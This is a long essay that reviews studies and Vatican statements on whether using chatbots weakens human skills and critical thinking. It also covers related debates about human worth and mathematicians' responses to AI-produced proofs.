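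Ordinary homework is probably closer to the programmers' situation. Contractor and Reyes held study time constant to measure how much students learn per hour with AI, but at home a pupil whose chatbot finishes her worksheet in five minutes can stop there. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that something like this has happened on a commercial mathematics platform. It covers millions of pupils' answers over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, and compares problems that a chatbot can easily do with problems that it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Pupils came to spend less time on the problems and learned less from them. The study infers AI's influence from these patterns, not from an experiment.

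*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes another long study of schoolchildren, a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary pupils in China for thirty months. After pupils took up AI, their homework marks rose but their marks in closed-book exams fell, and in the longer run they did worse in entrance examinations. This pattern suggests that they had not merely become lazy or unhappy, which would probably have lowered their homework marks too. But the researchers did not assign AI use at random. Pupils who turned to it may already have been starting to struggle, and that, rather than AI, may explain their falling exam marks.

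Competitive programmers leave unusually good records of how they practise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the training site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The study did not find this pattern among users who had made it into squads for the big international contests, which forbid AI. Either the best programmers know how to learn from AI, or the contests screen out everyone who doesn't. The study favours the second explanation. If it is right, an exam without AI can identify people who have learned, but does not by itself make anyone learn.

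Learning with AI is not necessarily bad for doctors either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with colonoscopy AI with doctors who had trained without it. The AI-trained group did better in their later examinations, but the study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have decided the result.

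The main experiments and trials compare as follows on the requirements for showing a lasting loss. All of them tested people without AI.

| Study | People | Separate group without AI | Time since last using AI | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | No, the same doctors earlier | None, still using it on other days | Worse |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | No, the same doctors earlier | Months | No clear change |
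| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | Yes | None | Slightly worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers learning a library | Yes | None | Worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students learning a subject | Yes | One week | Better |

The studies with the worst results tested people immediately, and the two that tested them later found no harm. Five studies of different tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, and there is at least one exception. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI were still behind later. In schools, where a loss would matter most, the effects of a bad year of learning can last simply because the class moves on to the next topic.

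Riva and colleagues observe that most of the evidence covers periods of minutes to weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to fix. Experiments that measure what people learn are limited to small groups and short periods. AI companies can observe millions of people for years, but they see only the work people do with the tool, not what those people could do without it.

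### Why surveys cannot settle it

Two surveys from 2025 are often cited in discussions of AI and critical thinking. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools had lower scores for critical thinking. Riva and colleagues, who summarise both surveys, point out that Gerlich's design cannot establish whether using AI caused the lower scores.

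An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that AI has no effect on how people think. In a firm of 200 employees, half score 80 on a test of critical thinking and half score 60. The weaker thinkers find reports hard to write, so 70 of them use a chatbot every day, compared with 30 of the stronger ones. The daily users then average 66 and the other employees 74. A survey would find that daily users score eight points lower, even though using AI did not affect their thinking.

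Asking more people would only measure the eight points more precisely. Gerlich's analysis traces the link through cognitive offloading, with frequent users offloading more and people who offload more scoring lower. This does little to show that AI use causes the lower scores, because the same pattern would appear if people who find reasoning difficult used AI to avoid it. Age, education or a dull job could also make someone both a heavy user and a low scorer.

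The bias can also run in the other direction. If clever and curious people take up a new tool first, a survey might find no difference in ability between users and non-users even if the tool were reducing the ability of everyone who used it. So finding no difference would not show that the tool is harmless.

Lee's survey is also limited because it covered what people do while they use AI, not what they can do without it, and the reductions in effort were "self-reported", as the paper's subtitle states. An accountant who trusts a chatbot to alphabetise a list and doesn't check the result is thinking less critically about that list, but she is also behaving sensibly. The finding about confidence is useful to an employer who wants to know when staff will miss the machine's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that anyone's judgement has declined.

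Experiments can run into the same difficulty when participants choose how much help to take. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last round. But people who ask for help are often the ones who are stuck, so some of them might have done worse anyway. The first round helps because it measures each person's ability beforehand. Assigning the AI at random is better still, because both groups then have about the same mix of weak and strong participants.

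### What this means for the three losses in paragraph 46

Researchers have tested only part of what worried the Commission, mostly the part about skill. The Vatican document names calculation, translation and reasoning as operations that people delegate to machines. Liu and colleagues tested calculation, and the tasks given to the programmers and puzzle solvers required reasoning. None of these studies covers translation, though millions of people were using machines to translate years before chatbots appeared, and it would be simple to test whether their foreign-language skills have declined.

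The Commission's claim that relying on AI "could diminish" ability is fairly well supported for people who are still learning a skill and let the machine do the work. For people who already have the skill, the evidence so far supports only a temporary drop in ability, and even that is uncertain.

The evidence on creativity is weaker than the evidence on agility. Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. The writers had the AI's ideas in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether their own creativity had diminished. To test that, researchers would have to ask them for another story later, without AI.

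None of these studies was designed to measure the neglect of critical knowledge, but two come close. If critical knowledge means knowing why something is so, a quiz on the concepts behind a piece of code and a test on how carbon capture works both measure it on a small scale. The programmers who used AI did worse on the quiz, while the students who used AI did better on the test. These results don't support the idea that using AI makes people indifferent to explanations, and the students mostly used it to get explanations. But the Commission was describing a change in what people across a whole culture look for, which an experiment lasting an afternoon can't detect.

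The nearest evidence on the narrowing of knowledge, which the theologians fear most, comes from a different kind of research. Hao and colleagues (Nature, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who use AI publish more, but that their work as a whole covers a slightly narrower range of topics and is concentrated in areas with plentiful data. This is a modest version of what the Commission predicted, since researchers seem to be drifting towards the questions that AI can process. The study did not cover theology or ethics, and much of the AI in those papers is software for analysing data, not chatbots.

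A direct test would look at schools and universities, as paragraph 46 does. Researchers could collect exam papers and course lists from before and after a university began to teach and mark with AI, and compare them with those of a university that had not. They could count how often students still had to say whether something was right, or what it was for. The study would take a few years and could be done without recording brain activity.

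## Whether the manner of use can protect critical thinking

In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers in a hurry learned less with a chatbot. Students with a financial reason to learn, by contrast, learned more in Contractor and Reyes's study. This suggests that harm depends more on how people use AI than on whether they use it.

In paragraph 46, the International Theological Commission attributes the possible loss of mental agility to delegating operations such as reasoning, without distinguishing between kinds of tool or user. If delegation itself does the damage, a chatbot that gives only hints should do some harm too, because choosing the next step is part of reasoning. A school would then be safest if its pupils delegated as little as possible. Many designers of educational software think the problem is tools that supply answers without requiring effort. If they are right, a school can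 keep its chatbots, provided it changes how they respond when a pupil asks for the answer.

Suppose a pupil has to work out how many committees of three she can form from seven people. An ordinary chatbot tells her that there are 35 and shows the working. One that gives hints might ask how many people she can choose first, and how many are left after that. She multiplies 7 by 6 by 5 and gets 210. The chatbot then asks whether the order in which she picks them matters, and she realises that she has counted every committee six times. She has done most of the work, but the chatbot found her mistake.

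### Answers or hints in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared these two ways of helping in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classes in the ninth to eleventh grades at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four ninety-minute mathematics sessions, the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam with their books and laptops closed.

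The classes differed only in how they practised. Some had their textbooks and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", an ordinary chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems correctly than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor solved 127 per cent more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

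In the exam, the pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. This is a relative figure, so if the pupils without AI had averaged 60 marks, the chatbot users would have averaged about 50. The pupils who had practised with the tutor did about as well as those without AI.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes this result to pupils trying to use GPT-4 as a "crutch". They copied answers from the chatbot, so they finished more problems but practised less mathematics. This is a failure to acquire a skill, and the trial is better evidence of it than most because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random and tested everyone without them.

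The tutor raised practice scores more than the ordinary chatbot did, which is odd because the tutor was supposed to withhold answers. This was probably because the researchers had given it the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT-4 often got such problems wrong in 2023, and the ordinary chatbot had no answer key. The two chatbots therefore differed in both accuracy and how readily they gave answers, and the trial can't fully separate the effects of these differences. Some of the 17 per cent may have come from pupils who learned a wrong method. Copying seems the simpler explanation for most of it, but giving both chatbots the solutions would have made the comparison fairer.

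The tutor's result is also less encouraging than it first appears. Bastani and colleagues rightly stress that the safeguards removed nearly all the harm, but pupils who had solved more than twice as many practice problems should have learned something from the extra ones, and their exam marks show no sign of it. The committee problem suggests a reason, since knowing to ask whether order matters is most of what there is to learn about such problems, and a pupil whose tutor always asks may never learn to ask it herself. Even a hint takes over a little of the thinking, which gives some support to the Commission's broader claim.

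Pupils did not notice the difference. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where Hamsa Bastani teaches, reports that those who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. Pupils judge their progress by how well they do in practice, and these pupils had done well.

Like most of the experiments on lasting loss, the trial tested pupils immediately, so nobody knows whether the gap would have closed by the end of term. It also measured mathematics, not critical thinking. Still, a pupil who copied a wrong answer from GPT-4 had accepted a claim without testing it, and the ordinary chatbot gave pupils many wrong answers.

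### A physics tutor and a conducted classroom

A trial at Harvard had a much better result for AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 194 undergraduates on an introductory physics course over two weeks in autumn 2023, with one week on surface tension and the other on fluid flow. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor called PS2 Pal and the other in class, so differences between strong and weak students largely cancelled out.

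PS2 Pal had instructions to make students think and attempt a problem before it revealed the answer, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Gregory Kestin also gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class. The class was a demanding comparison because it used "active learning", in which students work on problems together and the teacher explains things only after they have struggled for a while. Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, which summarises the preprint, reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. They also said they felt more engaged and motivated.

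The Harvard scientists argue that ChatGPT without such guidance lets students complete assignments without thinking critically. They may well be right, but their trial did not test this, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. The gain might have come from making students try first, or from letting each work at her own pace, which a lecturer with a full room cannot do. The test came soon after the lesson, so it does not show whether the gain lasted. Because students did the AI lesson at home, the result is evidence of unaided ability only if they put the tutor away before they answered. Kestin told The Hechinger Report that he does not mean to suggest AI should replace professors.

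*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank working paper, reports on a six-week after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria, that used an ordinary chatbot with teachers as the safeguard. First-year pupils at public senior secondary schools practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Teachers began each session with a suggested prompt, went round offering guidance and further prompts, and ended with a short exercise in which pupils reflected on what they had done.

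The pupils took the final test with pen and paper. Those in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher overall than the comparison group, but the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which pupils would almost certainly learn from six weeks with Copilot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* also reports a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in English, which is the more useful figure. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 59 per cent of her classmates.

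That is a good result for six weeks, but it isn't clear how much of it came from the chatbot. The World Bank researchers assigned pupils to the programme at random, so the two groups were alike at the start. However, the comparison pupils had no extra lessons, and six weeks of extra English with an attentive teacher and no chatbot would presumably have helped too. The trial does show that pupils can use an ordinary chatbot regularly, at least with a teacher in the room, and still score higher than the comparison group on a test taken without it.

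### Users who make the effort anyway

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that people can also provide the safeguard themselves. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers in their experiment and sorted those who had a chatbot by how they used it. Twelve let it write their code, relied on it more and more, or had it fix their errors, and these groups averaged below 40 per cent on the later quiz. Another twelve asked it about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, and averaged 65 per cent or more, about the same as the people who worked without AI. Two of these twelve had the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code.

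All the programmers had the same chatbot, so its design cannot explain the difference. But they chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. The groups were also very small. Contractor and Reyes's trial is stronger on this point because they assigned access to AI at random, and their students did well with tools that had no built-in restrictions.

In the last session of the MIT essay experiment, the people who switched to ChatGPT were returning to familiar topics. This weakens the experiment as support for the advice to think first and use the chatbot afterwards, for which people sometimes cite it. The senior patent lawyers who improved after working with AI are a better example of people who used their own judgement when working with it.

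The trials suggest that delegating reasoning doesn't always do noticeable harm. Nor do they show that everything depends on the tool, since people did well with ordinary chatbots in Nigeria and in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. The outcome seems to depend on whether the learner still does the thinking the exercise was meant to require. A program that gives hints can ensure this, as can a teacher or the learner herself. If none of them does, an ordinary chatbot makes that thinking very easy to skip.

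### What the Vatican asks of schools

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* does not recommend banning chatbots, restricting them or teaching pupils to use them well. Its advice on education is much more general. In paragraph 103 the Commission complains that young people, especially in the West, often plan their lives around a profession and economic security and lack any sense of being called to something. It wants educators to encourage a "culture of vocation", in which pupils see their lives as a gift and learn to feel responsible for others. In paragraph 158 it invites academics, artists and politicians, among others, to work with theologians across disciplines.

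The invitation at least addresses the danger that the Commission ranks highest, that knowledge will be reduced to what AI can process. If medical students discuss a dying patient with a philosopher as well as a statistician, somebody will ask whether prolonging his life is good for him. But the invitation doesn't help a student who can no longer calculate a dose.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) included a section headed "Do not renounce your ability to think" in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message of 24 January for the Church's annual World Day of Social Communications. He writes that AI can help people manage tasks, but that in the long run "choosing to evade the effort of thinking for ourselves" threatens to diminish cognitive, emotional and communication skills. He also criticises "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an all-knowing friend or an oracle.

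The pope's statement is close to the Commission's sentence about mental agility, but the Commission blames delegating, while the pope blames avoiding effort and believing whatever the machine produces. A student who uses PS2 Pal and struggles with each problem before she sees the answer has delegated something, but she has not avoided the effort of thinking. The pope's version therefore fits the trials better. But he offers no more evidence than the Commission does, since the only footnote in his message cites Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop.

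He objects partly on moral grounds. Surrendering one's mental capacities to machines, he writes, would mean burying the talents one has been given. He is alluding to a parable in which a servant hides his master's money in the ground instead of putting it to work, and is at fault even though he returns all of it. On this view, a person who lets a machine think for her would also be at fault, even if a later test showed no decline in her abilities.

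The pope's main proposal is to teach "media, information and AI literacy" at every level of education, and to extend it to older adults and people on the margins of society. He wants people to learn how algorithms shape what they see, how AI systems become biased and how the companies behind them make money. He also wants them to treat AI systems as tools and always check the sources these systems give against other sources. He compares this literacy to the basic literacy people needed after the industrial revolution.

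In his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, published in May, Leo XIV moves from what individuals should learn to who should teach it. Its section on education looks to a renewed alliance of families, schools, communities and public institutions. *Safeguarding the Human from the Classroom* (SJES, 2026), a reading of that section from the Jesuits' secretariat for social justice and ecology, argues that for Catholic schools and universities "digital governance", meaning an institution's decisions about technology, is an ethical duty and not a technical chore. These decisions include the ones that made the difference in Turkey, such as which chatbot pupils use when they practise.

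The most recent statement comes from Cardinal Michael Czerny, head of an interdepartmental Vatican commission on AI, who spoke at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome on 23 November 2026. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* reports that he called for forming young people in love of truth, intellectual humility and a desire for peace. Zazoom's *Czerny* (2026), which carries the Vatican's own news report, emphasises seeking the truth and *approfondimento*, going into a subject in depth. These are qualities of character, which schools cannot supply through technology.

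### How far the proposals match the trials

Researchers have tried approaches that resemble some of what the Church asks for. The resemblance is always loose, because none of these trials was designed to test Vatican proposals.

| Proposal | Who makes it | Nearest thing researchers have tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the effort to think for oneself | Leo XIV, January message | Hints in place of answers (Turkey) | Removed nearly all the harm, no gain |
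| AI literacy at all levels | Leo XIV, January message | Teachers guiding prompts and reflection (Nigeria) | Better English, though with extra lessons |
| Check AI's sources elsewhere | Leo XIV, January message | Not tested in these trials | Unknown |
| Govern technology as part of a school's mission | SJES, on the encyclical | Choosing pupils' chatbot for them (Turkey) | The choice affected exam marks |
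| Intellectual humility | Czerny | Comparing pupils' view of their learning with their results (Turkey) | AI users were too optimistic |
| Love of truth | Czerny | Paying students to learn (Contractor and Reyes) | Most sought explanations and learned more |
| A sense of vocation | The Commission | Not tested in these trials | Unknown |

AI literacy is the most popular of these proposals, and Bastani would probably support it, since she thinks that neither students nor teachers have yet been trained to use AI well. A pupil who has learned that chatbots invent sources will check whether a historian really wrote that reparations ruined the German economy. Checking sources is critical thinking in the ordinary sense, and it is a good reason to teach AI literacy. But such teaching would have helped much less with the Turkish students' use of AI as a crutch, because a pupil can know exactly how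 a language model works, confirm that 35 is the right number of committees, and still not have learned how to count them.

The pope asks developers to be open about their design principles and legislators to protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots. He does not ask anyone to build chatbots that make learners try a problem themselves first, though this is the remedy with the most direct evidence. This request would be easy to add and would suit his argument about effort.

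The Church also wants outcomes that these trials could not have detected. If a pupil passes her English test but has no idea what she wants to say to anybody, the Nigerian researchers would count her as a success, but the Commission would not. The methods used in the trials may even favour the kind of knowledge that the Commission expects to displace other kinds. The Turkish tutor worked from an answer key, which a school can supply for algebra but not for the question of whether a woman ought to forgive her father. A chatbot could still ask her good questions about that, but nobody could mark her answers in the same way, and schools under pressure to show results may use their tutoring programs for subjects that are easier to mark.

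A teacher can measure humility by asking pupils to predict their marks before an exam and comparing the predictions with their results. A pupil who expected 80 and got 50 learns that she overestimated her knowledge and that practising with a chatbot prepared her less well than she thought. Love of truth is harder to measure. Contractor and Reyes got students to look for explanations by paying them for what they learned, whereas Czerny presumably wants young people to look for them without being paid.

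### When an ordinary chatbot is one click away

That difference matters most outside the classroom. In Turkey, pupils practised at school with the chatbot the researchers had assigned to their class. A pupil at home who is tired of hints can get the answer from an ordinary chatbot in seconds. The study mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025 guides students with questions before it gives answers, but at launch students could turn it off at any time.

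None of the three trials offered pupils both kinds of chatbot, so they don't show which one pupils would choose. The Turkish figures allow a rough estimate of how much that choice could matter. A school might give every pupil the hint-giving tutor, but half of them might do their homework with an ordinary chatbot instead. If those pupils lost 17 per cent in the exam and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be about 8.5 per cent, and the tutor would have prevented only half of the harm. The true loss could be larger, because the pupils who switch are probably the ones who most want to copy, or smaller, if some switch only to check an answer they have already worked out.

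Guarded tools are therefore most useful where somebody can see which tool pupils are using. A school could have pupils practise more in class and set reading or preparation for home. It could also base marks on work done without AI, so that copied homework earns no marks. That gives pupils a reason to practise properly, but a weaker one than it should be, because those who rely on a chatbot tend to think they are learning well. Short unaided tests every week or two would correct that impression sooner than a final exam, while pupils still have time to change how they work.

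Much also depends on whether the pupil wants to understand the problem or only to finish it, and no setting in a program controls that. A pupil who wants to know why she has to divide by six will ask an ordinary chatbot to explain it, and she will probably learn from the reply. The Church is right to care about this motive, which gives its answer an advantage over the software designers', though nobody has yet shown that Catholic schools are better than others at instilling it.

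## Whether people become superfluous when machines think better

A pupil who wants to know why she has to divide by six has a reason to think even if a machine thinks better. Most paid thinking is different. A company employs a translator because it needs its contracts in French, and if a program translates them better for less money, the company no longer needs her. People who fear that machines will make humans superfluous generalize from cases like hers to everyone.

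### What the Commission means by the word

The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* uses "superfluous" three times, but never to describe people who use chatbots. Its closing paragraph describes a similar condition in different words.

| Paragraph | Who or what is superfluous | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Human mediation between believers and the sacred | Believers put their trust in search engines instead |
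| 58 | The present human condition, or particular human beings | They fall short of a transhumanist ideal of perfection |
| 101 | Nobody | God calls each person to something |
| 164 (without the word) | The weakest and most defenceless | They are "of no use to the workings of the more powerful" |

A priest has less to do when his parishioners take their spiritual questions to a search engine, but nobody has suggested that his life is worth less. In paragraph 58, the theologians fear such a suggestion about imperfect people, that they may no longer have a right to exist. The translator's loss of her job to a machine likewise has no bearing on her worth.

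In practice, losing a role can lead to contempt because, as paragraph 164 explains, the powerful may treat people they have no use for as waste. This seems the most plausible way for machines to make people superfluous, and it depends less on how well the machines think than on who has power. A translator with savings and a vote is in less danger than one without them. The Commission does not connect this passage with delegated thought, although it could have.

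### When dependence could not be reversed

The Commission comes closest to making that connection in paragraph 38, on general AI, a future technology that could replace all the "computational and operational aspects" of human intelligence. The Commission expects quantum processors to make it possible, which was a poor guess, since engineers have made rapid progress with conventional chips.

The Commission warns that if people have weakened or abandoned some of their own abilities, the consequences of general AI could escape human control. It says that "some" therefore suppose people will ask AI to manage the problems it has created, until the process becomes irreversible. The Commission names nobody who holds this view and cites no source, and it reports the view as a hypothesis rather than as its own prediction.

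Suppose a country lets AI run its electricity grid. The AI balances supply and demand more finely than any human team could, but one winter it causes a blackout. The engineers who used to run the grid have retired, so the operator asks the AI to prevent another blackout, which it does by making the grid even more complicated.

This circle holds only if AI keeps causing problems that people cannot solve without it, and people lose the relevant skills and cannot relearn them in time. If it takes five years to train a grid engineer and a city can last a week without power, nobody can switch the AI off and then start learning. But the country could train engineers while the AI ran the grid, and switch to them once they were ready. Dependence becomes irreversible only if nobody will pay for that training, nobody is left to teach, or the grid has become too complex for anyone to learn.

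To illustrate the first of these, suppose 100 engineers can run the grid by hand, a tenth of them retire each year, and an emergency would require 50. The operator has to train ten a year to keep the number steady. If it trains only four to save money, the number falls below 50 after about seventeen years and eventually levels off near 40. The saving looks sensible in any single year. The operator could still recover by training more people, as long as some of the remaining engineers can teach.

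The evidence so far includes no case of irreversible dependence. The accountants who lost their software could presumably relearn what they had forgotten, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear decline once the AI was gone. The Commission's statement that people "consciously" weaken their abilities is odd, because people who give up a skill on purpose know what they have lost and can change their minds. The Turkish pupils, who thought they had learned more than they had, are a better model of how a society might get into trouble.

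### Jonas's principle

The Commission answers the transhumanists by quoting what it calls the fundamental principle inherited from humanism, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of an authentically human life on earth" and do not destroy the future possibility of such a life. Note 63 cites an Italian edition of the philosopher Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). "Inherited" is a little misleading, because Jonas offered this as a new rule. He thought that older ethics, including Kant's, had not had to deal with technology that could harm people far in the future.

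The part of Jonas's principle about future possibility is the more useful one here. If a generation lets machines translate all its letters, its grandchildren can still learn French from books and from French people, but they could not escape a circle of dependence that had become irreversible. The principle therefore gives a strong reason to keep some people trained, but hardly any reason to worry about one pupil who delegates an essay to a machine.

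The principle does not settle the dispute with transhumanism, because so much depends on what "authentically" means. A transhumanist could accept the principle and add that wanting to exceed one's limits is as human as any other desire. The Commission partly agrees. In paragraph 23 it describes the desire to go beyond oneself as part of human nature, and objects only when going beyond the human means replacing or suppressing it.

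### A dignity nobody earns

In paragraph 2, the Commission grounds human worth in a dignity that each person receives as a free gift. Since this worth does not come from performance, a machine that outperforms a person cannot reduce it.

This fully answers the fear of becoming worthless for anyone who accepts it. But if a pupil who has never written an essay herself has the same dignity as Thomas Aquinas, the theologians seem to have no reason to mind whether she can write one.

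"Quo vadis, humanitas?" answers that the gift is also a task, which paragraph 2 calls "non-transferable". Paragraph 111 adds, in the words of an earlier Vatican declaration, that a person can express her dignity or obscure it by how she uses her freedom. A person is superfluous to a task only when someone or something else can do it in her place, so she can't become superfluous to a task that can't be handed over. For example, a machine that reasons better than a woman does might advise her on whether to forgive her father, but it cannot forgive him for her.

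The idea also helps distinguish harmless delegation from harmful delegation, which the Commission does not attempt in paragraph 46. Other people can translate a contract, so a woman who loses that skill can still do what only she can do. But she cannot decide anything for herself unless she can judge advice, so losing that ability would be serious.

The Commission cannot object to dependence as such, because in paragraph 118, on disability, it calls dependence and vulnerability integral to every human life. A man who cannot speak may rely entirely on a speech synthesiser to argue, apologise and make promises. In the Commission's terms, the device would harm him only if it began to choose his promises, so the amount of help matters less than whether he still makes the decisions.

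### Worth without a sacred origin

Transhumanists would instead improve people so that machines don't outthink them. The Commission's footnotes cite Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*. With an implant that let her work as fast as the program, the translator could have kept up without handing over her thinking. On this point the transhumanists are close to the theologians who fear that minds will grow duller, though both sides would probably dislike the comparison.

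The Commission is unfair to transhumanists in paragraph 58, when it writes that people seem to be accepted only if they "become more perfect". The footnote cites Aquinas on whether God could have made a better world, but no transhumanist. An eye surgeon can correct short sight without thinking that short-sighted people should not exist. Nick Bostrom, whom the Commission cites elsewhere, argued in 2005 that enhanced and unenhanced people could both have dignity.

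The worry in paragraph 59 about a divided society is much better. The theologians ask who would have access to enhancement and who would decide. If some translators had the implant, the others would have to compete with them as well as with machines, and a company would have no reason to hire those without it, however much transhumanists respected them.

A secular critic can reject both the religious ground and the transhumanist remedy. Giannini (2026), who teaches ethics and AI at the University of Naples Federico II, argues in *La macchina mutevole e l’uomo* ("The mutable machine and the human") that what is distinctive about human beings can be explained without a sacred origin. He is responding to Leo XIV's encyclical, but his objection applies equally to the Commission. He describes humans as animals that turned their fragility into bonds and their limits into language, and whose tools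 have been reshaping them ever since. He thinks their dignity emerges from biology, language and history rather than from grace.

Giannini worries about AI even though he sees humanity as an unfinished process, a view that might lead someone to welcome chatbots as the next stage. Search boxes finish people's questions and keyboards correct their words before they notice a mistake, and he thinks this constant anticipation is causing even the critical attitude to atrophy. People learn from their errors, so they learn less when a system removes those errors before they appear. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have learned from fixing their own errors, which supports his view. The fear of losing one's judgement to machines clearly doesn't depend on theology. Giannini calls for independent audits, real teaching about how AI works, and "zones of slowness" to protect attention.

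Giannini's account leaves open two questions that the Commission can answer, though only for readers who believe in the gift. If dignity emerged from language and reflection, what protects a person who has lost both? And if humans have no fixed form, why is the decline of criticism a loss and not just another change? Giannini could reply that dignity belongs to everyone born into this history, whatever they can do, and that people can judge some forms of life to be worse than others without assuming a fixed human nature. Both replies are reasonable, but he does not develop them.

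### What mathematicians want from mathematics

This question became a practical one for mathematicians in 2026. In early September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. On 6 October it released more than 700 research papers. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls the release a watershed but finds the papers "atrociously written" and some of them wrong.

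On 11 September, twenty-five Fields Medallists published a declaration, which one of them, Terence Tao, posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, one of the biggest open problems had been solved. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that companies treat problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to guide research. Whoever solved one had almost certainly found new ideas, which others then discussed and simplified for years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that this process will break down if machines produce true statements faster than people can absorb them. They expect other professions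 to face the same difficulty, because years of training have taught people to ask new questions as well as to produce answers.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, had not, but *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with a story that supports it. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to a cube. He took the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and wrote down the gaps between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), hoping to see why none of these was a cube. The gaps between the gaps were 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He discovered by experiment that repeatedly taking the gaps between *n*th powers always leads to a constant, *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He proved nothing, but when a teacher later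 explained difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

The boy could have learned from a chatbot within seconds that Euler had dealt with the case of cubes more than two hundred years earlier. His work was worthless as a way of finding out whether the theorem was true, but it gave him an understanding that he used later, and he remembers "happy hours" of playing with the numbers. A machine can find out whether a theorem is true without him. It can also help him understand the theorem, but he has to do the understanding himself, and he benefits from the hours of play only if he is the one playing.

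Gowers refused to sign because he thinks mathematicians differ about which of these comes first. Some solve problems in order to understand, and others, including him, try to understand in order to solve problems. He does not want to tell either kind that their temperament is wrong. The second kind lose more to AI, because nobody can be the first to solve a problem that a machine has already solved. His own research group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to find proofs by studying how people find them, and language models then found proofs without the group's insights. He writes that one of the main motivations for the work has gone, but he still finds the study of human proof valuable.

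In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász of Oxford makes the strongest case for putting results first. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but decline because they value the human process of running experiments. If mathematical problems matter to the public, he argues, excluding AI from them is just as wrong, and if they don't, the public may ask why it pays for them. He compares mathematicians who defend the slower human process to a coachman who sees the first cars and says the real purpose of travel was the scenery.

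This is convincing against people who want to reserve problems for humans, but the medallists did not ask for that. The comparison with cancer is also weaker than it seems. A drug cures patients even if nobody knows why it works, whereas much of the public benefit of pure mathematics comes through people who understand it. Engineers already use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, for example, and a proof about smoothness will probably change nothing in their work until someone learns a new method from it. Juhász partly agrees, since he stresses that others can study a readable proof. The remaining dispute is whether there will be enough trained people to do so.

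Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less troubled by that prospect. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not digested, and the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He adds that finding longitude at sea once took great skill, and that nobody now regrets having satellites to do it. But this example doesn't apply to someone who wants to know why the method works and not just where the ship is.

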